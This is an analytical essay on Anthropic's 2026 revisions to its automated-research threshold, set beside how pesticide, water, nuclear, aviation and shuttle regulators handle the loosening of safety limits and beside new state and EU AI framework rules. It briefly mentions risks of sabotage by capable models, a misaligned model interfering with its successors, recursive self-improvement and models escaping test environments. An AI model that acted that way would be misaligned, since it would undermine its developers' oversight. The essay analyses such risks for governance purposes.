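|---|---|---|---|
| Security | ASL-3 | At least ASL-4 | Ambitious security research; defense against states is only a recommendation to the industry |
| Misaligned goals | Affirmative case | Affirmative case expected | Alignment tests and a Risk Report; a strong argument for safety is only a recommendation |
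| Training and release | Restricted until safeguards are ready | Restricted until safeguards are ready | Delay only in two competitive situations |
| Unclear evidence | Act as though the model has crossed | Act as though the model has crossed | Anthropic uses its judgment |
| Public outside review | Not required | Not required | Required if a Risk Report covers a model over the threshold and omits important information |

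This revision changed the definition of the automated research threshold and loosened the duties attached to it. A model that could replace every entry-level researcher but not double the pace of progress would no longer cross it. Anthropic kept part of the old duty under a new threshold for models with enough access and skill to commit serious sabotage. It promised to describe these models' abilities, behavior and monitoring in its Risk Reports. It expects to be able to argue strongly that they will not cause a catastrophe, but doesn't guarantee it.

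The timing looks bad, because Anthropic dropped the lower level just as it was becoming hard to rule out. One innocent explanation is that Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite for a year, and Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. But Anthropic also wrote in version 3.0 that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards, and it had just removed an earlier threshold of that kind. A precautionary drafter would have kept it, and judging by Opus 4.6, doing so would have added very little burden.

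Dropping the rule for doubtful cases was probably more important than changing the definition of the threshold. Since version 3.0, a model crosses the threshold when Anthropic determines that it has. The new policy has no instruction to err toward caution when tests are unclear, even though the company cited uncertainty about future tests as a reason for the rewrite.

### What counts as double

Readers soon noticed that the new definition could mean doubling either the productivity of researchers or the rate at which AI improves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) adopted the second meaning. In its example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which gives a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, so the scaleup for that year is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, not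 18-fold.

Doubling researchers' productivity would usually achieve less, because researchers still have to wait for chips. Suppose it brought two years' gains in algorithms in one year and left the growth of computing power unchanged. Algorithms would improve 9-fold and computing power would grow 3-fold, for a total scaleup of 27-fold. The normal yearly scaleup is 9-fold, so this is one and a half times the normal rate, since 27 is 3³ and 9 is 3². On these figures, Anthropic chose the reading under which the threshold is reached later.

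Two measures of AI's contribution can differ just as widely. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that a typical Anthropic engineer wrote eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that research need not have sped up nearly as much, because other work becomes the bottleneck, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree. For example, if coding takes up half of a 100-day project and AI makes the coding eight times faster, the project still takes about 56 days, which is only about 1.8 times as fast.

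Version 3.1 gave two ways to cross the threshold. The first was that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second was for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. In the second case, it also had to be plausible that automation was responsible for much of the increase and that the trend could lead to still faster progress. Anthropic said on its website that these clarifications did not significantly change the substance, though it acknowledged "some substantive changes" in its changelog. The April revision corrected a definition and left the duties unchanged. Because of the words "or expect", Anthropic no longer had to wait for faster progress to appear in its results before acting.

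In July 2026, Anthropic revised the second route again to exclude cases where AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but progress from other sources slows enough that the overall pace stays constant or falls. Progress must now be double the fastest rate sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI, as well as double the rate Anthropic would expect without that help. A continuing trend must also seem "likely" to produce further acceleration, where previously it only had to be possible.

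Suppose, in the same example, that a chip shortage stops computing power from growing, so that people working without AI would achieve only a threefold scaleup in a year. AI then triples that, restoring the old ninefold rate. Under the April wording, this crosses the threshold, because two years at the threefold rate would also produce a ninefold scaleup. Under the July wording, progress must also be double the old rate, which means fitting two years of ninefold growth into one for an 81-fold scaleup, so ninefold falls far short.

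Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should catch the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next. If AI only offsets a slowdown, the pace of development may hold steady. The second baseline also protects against false alarms, since an ordinary recovery from a slow period can look like acceleration.

The argument is sound about runaway progress. But other dangers depend on how much of the research AI does, regardless of its speed. In the example, AI accounts for half of all progress on Anthropic's scale, and a misaligned model in that position would have many chances to interfere with its successors. The slowdown might also end. If the chip shortage eased, the yearly scaleup would jump from ninefold to 27-fold without any improvement in the models.

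The July revision corrected a definition, which also narrowed the cases in which the duties apply. The revision was not based on a finding that the excluded case was safe. Anthropic could have kept the April test as a trigger for better monitoring and outside review, and used the July test for more burdensome measures.

### The August estimate and METR's assessment

Meanwhile, the models themselves were becoming harder to test. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices about what to measure and prioritize on a more open-ended task. The pace of progress therefore became the more important evidence.

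Anthropic's August risk report included an unreleased model, Model 2, that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company was not broadly slowing its development. According to The Next Web, Anthropic estimated in the public version of the report that AI had made research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast.

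The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

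In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that METR thought the public report understated the acceleration, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then. "Less than two" was therefore probably true, but it did not show how close the estimate was to two or how uncertain Anthropic was.

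METR published a broader study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing, but they did not test the unreleased models. METR concluded that, on tasks with clearly defined goals, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at roughly double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025.

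The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising over the next year.

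These figures do not quite show that Anthropic had crossed its threshold on observed progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18. AI then made progress 1.6 times as fast, well short of double. With the same 80 percent share, doubling would require an overall pace about 2.7 times the old rate, near the top of METR's interval. The calculation is rough because the 80 percent is a subjective estimate and AI may already have contributed before October 2025.

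METR also had evidence it could not publish. Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers speed up. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the study and the policy, thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration had probably already been crossed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her and points out that the acceleration is much harder to see in public models alone. Outsiders relying on those models would have had good reason to think nothing unusual was happening.

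### Crossing on expectation

Anthropic changed its position across three versions of its share sale filing, which Zinner compared. On October 26, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had happened before and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10, it said it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on its overall pace of progress and on the models it expected to build, and not on the performance of its existing ones.

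The day before, Anthropic had said in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is heading. But Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

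Deciding on expectation was the cautious choice because benchmarks record research that has already happened, and a company that waited for them would always act late. The April wording, a revision to a living document, let Anthropic act earlier than a stricter demand for proof would have allowed.

The decision required very little of Anthropic, however. It had already begun much of the security and alignment work that its policy lists alongside the threshold. The policy requires an outside review only if a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. Anthropic based its decision on future models and said that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. The November 10 filing, though, dropped an earlier statement that Anthropic had not designated any current model as over it. Anthropic's promise to delay when it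 has a clear lead is also unlikely to apply, since by Amodei's account American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Later that month Anthropic did delay its next model, but the threshold didn't require it to.

Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have needed ASL-4 security before it could train or deploy such a model. It dropped that commitment less than nine months before the condition was met. But Anthropic had cited competition as its reason for dropping the commitment to pause, and METR's findings alone do not refute that reason.

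### What earlier action would have cost

Under its old rule for cases of doubt, Anthropic would have had to act by the August report at the latest, because a company that thinks it has plausibly passed a threshold cannot easily show that it probably hasn't. The models in question date from July 15, almost four months before the November determination. Effective compute would grow about fourfold in that time at the doubled rate in Anthropic's example, compared with twofold at the normal rate. A fourfold increase was enough to require a complete new round of tests under the 2024 and 2025 policies.

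The burden would have depended on which duties came with the rule. Under the 2026 duties, crossing the threshold in August would mostly have meant a mandatory outside review if the public report omitted important information, and more urgency for monitoring and alignment work already under way. In the earlier illustration, a precaution with a burden of 5 units is worth taking once the chance of a harm of 100 units exceeds about 5 percent. Anthropic's word, "plausible", suggests a higher probability.

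Under the 2025 duties, acting in August would have meant pausing until Anthropic could protect its model weights from states, possibly for years. In the same illustration, a pause is warranted only if the danger is more than about 33 percent likely. Most of the researchers closest to the evidence doubted that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, and METR judged the catastrophic risk low. The precautionary reply does not clearly require a pause on that evidence, though it would have justified preparing for one.

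Loosening the duties in February therefore meant that Anthropic had much less to lose by admitting it might have crossed the threshold. Karnofsky had hoped that assessors would be more candid once a finding of danger no longer forced a pause. In August they were candid in private, but the public version of their report left out the most important qualification. Readers learned of it because Anthropic had voluntarily let METR see the full report. Anthropic could correct this without restoring any promise to pause by requiring an outside review whenever it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, rather than only after concluding that one has.

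## How laws and other industries control the relaxing of safety limits

Anthropic decides for itself when to revise its thresholds. In industries that governments have regulated for decades, a company usually has to convince somebody else before it can relax a safety limit. The evidence it needs and the people it must convince vary a good deal.

### The children's factor for pesticides

In 1993 a committee of the National Research Council reported that American limits on pesticides in food made too little allowance for children. Children eat more for their weight than adults do and may be more sensitive to some chemicals, but often nobody had tested whether they were. Congress responded with the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to add a tenfold safety factor for infants and children and allows a different factor only if "reliable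 data" show that it will be safe for them.

The tenfold children's factor comes on top of the usual division by 100. Suppose animals tolerate 1 milligram of a pesticide per kilogram of body weight each day. Dividing by 100 allows people 0.01 milligrams, and the children's factor cuts that to 0.001. EPA can raise the limit back to 0.01 if good studies show that young animals are no more sensitive than adults and it knows how much of the pesticide children consume.

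Congress meant the factor to cover gaps in the data as well as harm to children. A manufacturer can therefore get a looser limit by paying for the missing study, but it risks the study showing a danger.

EPA has some discretion over what counts as reliable, and courts check how it uses that discretion. In 2008 a federal appeals court accepted computer models of drinking water as reliable data, but sent several decisions back because EPA had not adequately explained its choice of a threefold factor. In a preliminary assessment in 2011, EPA dropped the extra factor for chlorpyrifos, a common insecticide, but it restored the factor in 2014 because studies of exposed children had raised doubts it could not resolve about harm to the developing brain. Under this law, unresolved doubt was enough to justify the stricter limit, as the precautionary reply recommends.

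### Water permits and the ban on backsliding

American factories and sewage plants need a permit to discharge pollutants into rivers, and each permit lasts up to five years. In 1987 Congress amended the Clean Water Act to stop regulators from weakening many of a permit's limits when they renew, reissue or modify it. This "anti-backsliding" rule is the closest of these laws to the strong claim that revisions should only tighten limits, but Congress did not make it absolute. EPA guidance describes the ban on weakening limits that protect water quality as conditional.

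EPA's *NPDES Permit Writers' Manual* (2010) lists the main exceptions. Regulators may relax a limit if the plant has changed substantially, or if they now have information that would have justified a weaker limit when they issued the permit. They may also correct technical mistakes and misreadings of the law. Under the act, the exception for mistakes applies to limits that a permit writer set by professional judgment because no national standard existed, which are the limits that most resemble an AI developer's first thresholds.

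The exception for new information has two restrictions. Revised regulations, guidance and test methods do not count as new information, so a plant can't get a weaker limit just because laboratories have changed how they measure a pollutant. And if the original limit protected the quality of a particular body of water, the change must reduce the pollutants discharged.

Anthropic's decision to drop its sixfold buffer would probably fail under a rule like this. The company said the science was too immature to support a precise figure, but that information would not have justified a smaller buffer in 2023. Its change to the self-replication threshold would have a better chance of passing, because Anthropic had concluded that the ASL-3 safeguards were unnecessary at that level. A regulator would still want to see the evidence.

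The act also provides for limits that prove impossible to meet. If a plant has installed the required treatment equipment and run it properly but still can't comply, regulators may reset the limit to what the plant has actually achieved, as long as the new limit is no looser than the national standard in force at the time. Karnofsky complained that nobody could reach Anthropic's higher security levels in time. Under the water rule, Anthropic would have had to build the required defenses and find that they fell short before it could relax the commitment. Instead it gave up the commitment before declaring that any model needed that level of security. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because the equipment a water permit requires already exists.

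Both polluters and their opponents can take a permit decision to court. The Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Texas Mun. Power Agency v. Administrator* describes a power agency that asked EPA to delete conditions from its permit. EPA refused, and the court upheld the refusal. It ruled that a polluter cannot use a modification request to bring a full challenge after the deadline has passed. Modification lets EPA correct routine errors, and polluters may not use it to relax their limits freely.

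In *Rio Hondo Land v. EPA*, published by CounselStack, Rio Hondo objected that a 2017 permit allowed more nitrogen than the previous one. EPA had relied on a 2016 study by New Mexico's environment department of how much nitrogen the water could take. The court found that the agency had reasonably relied on the study and had correctly applied one of the exceptions to the ban on loosening permits. It also noted that Rio Hondo had no new information that cast doubt on the study's figures. A ban with exceptions can therefore allow a justified loosening, though this one had to be defended in court.

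### Small increases in nuclear risk

An American nuclear plant owner who wants to relax a license condition applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018, Regulatory Guide 1.174) explains how the owner can justify the change. The guide uses estimates of how often, per year of operation, an accident would damage a reactor's core.

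| Increase in the yearly frequency of core damage | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it without requiring a calculation of the plant's total |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Would not normally consider it |

For accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby can be protected, every figure is ten times stricter. The NRC treats the boundaries as approximate because the calculations behind them are approximate too. The owner must show that the methods and data are good enough, and NRC staff judge the whole application for themselves.

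A small number is not enough by itself. The plant must also keep adequate safety margins and several layers of defense: a design that withstands hazards, systems that prevent core damage, a structure that contains radioactive material, and arrangements to shelter or evacuate the public. The NRC wants these layers because they offer some protection against failures that nobody has foreseen and the calculation therefore omits. The owner must also monitor the plant after the change, in case the assumptions behind it were wrong.

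The NRC says it could in theory have let owners drop every measure that adequate protection did not require. It chose a more restrictive policy "because of uncertainties", and because new safety issues keep emerging even in a mature industry. This is the reasoning of the precautionary reply, but the NRC drew a more moderate conclusion, which is to allow loosening in small steps and keep a margin above the minimum.

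Ten changes that each add slightly less than 1 in 1,000,000 to the risk would together add almost 1 in 100,000, so the NRC expects decision-makers to track the cumulative effect. If an owner combines several changes in one request and any of them increases risk, the owner must quantify what each one contributes. The owner may not offset a higher risk from fairly likely accidents with a lower risk from rare ones such as earthquakes. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite also combined changes, adding regular Risk Reports and removing the commitment to pause. Nobody was required to estimate the effect of each part, and outsiders such as Williams and Freund had to judge the balance for themselves.

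The NRC must also justify making a licensed plant safer. Under the federal regulation reproduced in eCFR's *Backfitting*, it must normally show that a new requirement would substantially increase overall protection and that the benefit justifies the cost. It must also consider whether the change would make the plant more complicated to run, which can be dangerous. These tests do not apply if the plant is violating its license or if the change is necessary for adequate protection. In the second case, the NRC must always require the change.

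ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987) summarizes the ruling behind that exception, which found that the previous version of the regulation was illegal because it let the NRC consider economic costs improperly. The NRC issued a new version the next year, and since then cost has counted only for protection beyond the adequate level.

American nuclear regulation therefore makes safety limits hard to tighten or loosen, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the change. It resembles two-way recalibration more than a ban on loosening does, but it depends on a minimum standard that neither side can negotiate away. AI developers have no such agreed minimum, so a rule requiring every new safeguard to be worth its cost could lock in a standard that was too weak from the start.

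Regulators can also face pressure to loosen their rules. In July 2026 the NRC proposed its most comprehensive update to reactor licensing in decades, which its chairman said would strip out "rigid frameworks". The commission cited decades of operating experience, the kind of evidence that could justify relaxing a rule. It also cited the need for energy, a 2024 law and a presidential order, none of which is evidence about safety.

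### How far a twin-engine airliner may fly

If one engine of a two-engine airliner stops, the crew has to reach an airport using the other engine. For this reason, American rules long required these airplanes to stay within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport. Airlines wanted more direct routes across oceans, and as engines became more reliable, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let them fly farther from airports. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) records these changes.

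| Time from an airport | First allowed | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 1977 | Routes in the Caribbean |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | About 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours; a year's experience with the airplane |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | No more than 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours; a year's experience at 120 minutes |
| 207 minutes | 2000 | North Pacific only, when weather or airport conditions rule out a 180-minute route |
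| Beyond 207 minutes | 2007 | Certain remote parts of the world |

Under the shutdown rates in the FAA's 1988 guidance, the longer limit did not increase the danger. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, an engine stops about once every 20,000 hours, so the chance of losing the second engine during a two-hour diversion is about 1 in 10,000 if the engines fail independently. At 0.02 per 1,000 hours, the chance over a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000. The permitted diversion became 50 percent longer, but the risk of losing the second engine during it fell by 40 percent. Diversions also became rarer, because the first engine was less likely to stop.

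Similarly, an AI developer that raised its trigger because better tests had narrowed its uncertainty would relax the visible limit while holding the risk steady.

The FAA normally required each airplane-engine combination to have at least 250,000 engine-hours of service. At the target rate, engines would shut down about five times in that period. If the true rate were 0.05 per 1,000 hours, the chance of five or fewer shutdowns would be only about 1.5 percent, so a good record was unlikely to be luck. The manufacturer also had to investigate any shutdowns and list the changes needed to prevent more.

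After granting approval, the FAA continued to track engine shutdowns across the world's fleet, and it could shorten the permitted distance or withdraw approval. The FAA says it will not revoke an airline's approval solely because of a high shutdown rate, and it looks for a common cause first. In a small fleet, a single shutdown can produce a high rate. Ten twin-engine airplanes flying ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours in a year, so one shutdown gives a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the 0.01 limit that the 2007 rule applies in some cases.

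Making the longer routes conditional on reliability also seems to have improved the engines. Before the program began in 1985, the FAA thought 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours was the best the industry could achieve. By 2007 rates had fallen to 0.01 or lower, and the FAA attributes much of the improvement to its own design and maintenance requirements. The agency has an interest in that conclusion, and engines might have improved anyway. Still, the prospect of longer routes gave manufacturers a strong commercial reason to fix faults, which they would not have had under a permanent 60-minute limit.

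Boeing did not want to wait for years of service before its 777 could fly long routes. The FAA created a process that replaced service records with ground and flight tests, and with proof that the new airplane did not repeat the design faults of earlier ones. According to Air & Space's *Old Faithful*, Boeing pressed the FAA to approve the 777 for 180 minutes from the day of delivery, but European regulators limited their airlines to 120 minutes for a year. The two authorities disagreed about how far tests could replace experience. The FAA's approach is more relevant to AI developers, who can rarely wait for a long service record, but it relied on Boeing's engineers knowing from earlier airplanes which faults to look for.

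### O-ring damage before Challenger

The space shuttle program relaxed a limit without good evidence. In the shuttle's booster rockets, a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against hot gas. The design did not allow for gas damaging the rings. On the second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one of them to a depth of about a twentieth of an inch.

Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, cut notches deeper than the damage into test rings. The rings still held at well above the normal pressure, so the engineers concluded that the erosion was an acceptable risk. More damage followed, and in April 1985 gas burned through a primary ring and began to erode the backup. NASA then made the problem a formal constraint on launches, but a manager waived the constraint for each flight after that.

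The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Managers held the required reviews and recorded their reasons, but each time they extended what counted as normal to include the latest damage, and the next review started from that new standard. Vaughan rejected the common explanation that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to a schedule.

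On January 27, 1986, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching Challenger if the booster joints were colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature in their experience. NASA managers disputed the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Engineers later testified that they had felt obliged to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove it safe. The shuttle broke apart the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

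NASA and the FAA both widened a limit after watching how a machine performed, but the FAA did so because engines were failing less often, and NASA did so because the rings kept suffering damage without causing a disaster. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, objected to the claim that erosion only a third of the way to the failure point gave the rings a safety factor of three. The rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that the engineers did not understand the joint.

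Safe flights were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. If each launch had a 2 percent chance of disaster, the shuttle would still have completed its first 24 flights without one about 62 percent of the time. Likewise, an AI developer would be wrong to conclude that a trigger was too low because it had released several models that passed the trigger without a catastrophe.

NASA responded to a surprise with more tests, as the precautionary reply advises. The engineers had tested whether a damaged ring could still seal, but they had not settled why gas was reaching it. A better analysis of data they already had would have helped more. The night before the launch, they looked mainly at flights with ring damage, which showed no clear link with temperature. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below and on only three of the twenty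 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, a pattern this lopsided would occur about once in 300 times.

### Why AI is harder to regulate this way

Aviation regulators could base a limit on the rate of engine shutdowns because shutdowns are common enough to count and rarely kill anyone. AI developers have no record of the catastrophes they want to prevent, but they do have lesser failures, such as jailbreaks and models escaping test environments. A regulator could require a low rate of these failures before letting a developer relax a safeguard. Developers would first need to count the failures in the same way and report all of them.

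Even a complete record would go out of date quickly. An engine design stays in service for decades, so its first 250,000 hours are good evidence about the next 250,000, but a new AI model may fail in ways its predecessors never did. The FAA made airlines wait a year at 120 minutes before moving to 180, and took thirty years to get from 75 minutes to the 2007 rule. Anthropic rewrote its automated research threshold four times in less than two years, and during a one-year wait it would release several generations of models. Such rapid change makes it harder to justify loosening from experience, and it also means that a mistake in a threshold can become serious before a slow regulator corrects it.

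The older regimes also apply the same limit to every company in the market. An airline that kept within 120 minutes did not have to worry that an American rival would ignore the FAA and fly farther. Anthropic's collective-action argument for dropping its commitment to pause would have been weak there, because a regulator could have refused the rival permission too. A pesticide maker or a power company has to ask the regulator for a looser limit. These regulators are not fully independent. Manufacturers pay for much of the data that EPA reads, and Boeing pressed the FAA hard over the 777. But in both cases the agency made the decision, and it would not profit from approval.

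### Who may revise an AI framework, and how

California's law on safety frameworks, SB 53, requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year (DLA Piper, 2025). A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define a material modification, and the developer can publish the justification after making the change.

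New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act similarly requires developers with revenues above $500 million to review their frameworks annually and publish a justification for any material change, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

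California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) and New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* treat loosening and tightening alike. Whether a developer doubled its buffer or abolished it, it would have the same duty to explain. This was a deliberate choice of method, since both texts use the same sentence to give their aim as "more transparency". Both leave safety partly to the care that developers take.

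Publishing a reason still has some value because outsiders can check it against the facts and remember it later, as they can with Anthropic's claim that competition made pausing alone pointless. Both laws also require developers to comply with the frameworks they publish and forbid materially false statements. But the duty to comply gives companies another reason to promise little in those frameworks.

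A developer can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that the law covers. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's law and kept the RSP as a voluntary policy. If Anthropic changes only the RSP, the law doesn't seem to require it to justify the change, though it has published reasons for most of its changes.

The European Union goes further in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which developers can choose to follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework has become inadequate. When they change a framework, they must record how and why, and give the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of the updated version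 within five business days.

The code also limits the content of a revision. Signatories must keep their frameworks at least up to the state of the art. When judging whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for the limits of their tests, including under-elicitation, and for doubts about whether their safeguards work. A signatory that removed its margin because its tests were unreliable would have trouble defending the change, since unreliable tests are one reason for the margin. But the code does not set the size of the margin. The state of the art also depends partly on what leading developers do, so if they all loosened their frameworks together, the standard might become weaker.

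The companies' own procedures mostly concern who approves changes. Under the RSP as it stood in May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promised to publish each new version before it took effect, which is stricter than California's 30 days. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

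OpenAI may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It has said that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and determine that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It has also said that it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions resemble the exceptions for water permits, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. They also don't apply when OpenAI loosens a rule for another reason, such as doubts about its tests.

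| Rules | Who decides on a revision | What must accompany it | Is loosening harder than tightening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The developer | A published justification within 30 days | No |
| New York, from 2027 | The developer | A published justification | No |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, supervised by the AI Office | A record of how and why, and a copy for the AI Office | Yes, indirectly, through the required margin and the state of the art |
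| Anthropic, May 2025 | The board, after consulting the trust | Publication in advance and a log of changes | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Company leaders, with board oversight | An internal review | Only when OpenAI cites a rival |

None of these rules requires a developer to show an outsider that a looser threshold is safe before adopting it. EPA, the NRC and the FAA all require something similar. New York may be able to move closer to that requirement without new legislation, because its act gives rulemaking power to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If that power is broad enough, the office could treat every raised threshold as a material change and require the developer's justification to include evidence for the change. It could also refuse to accept the unreliability of the developer's own tests as evidence for raising a threshold.
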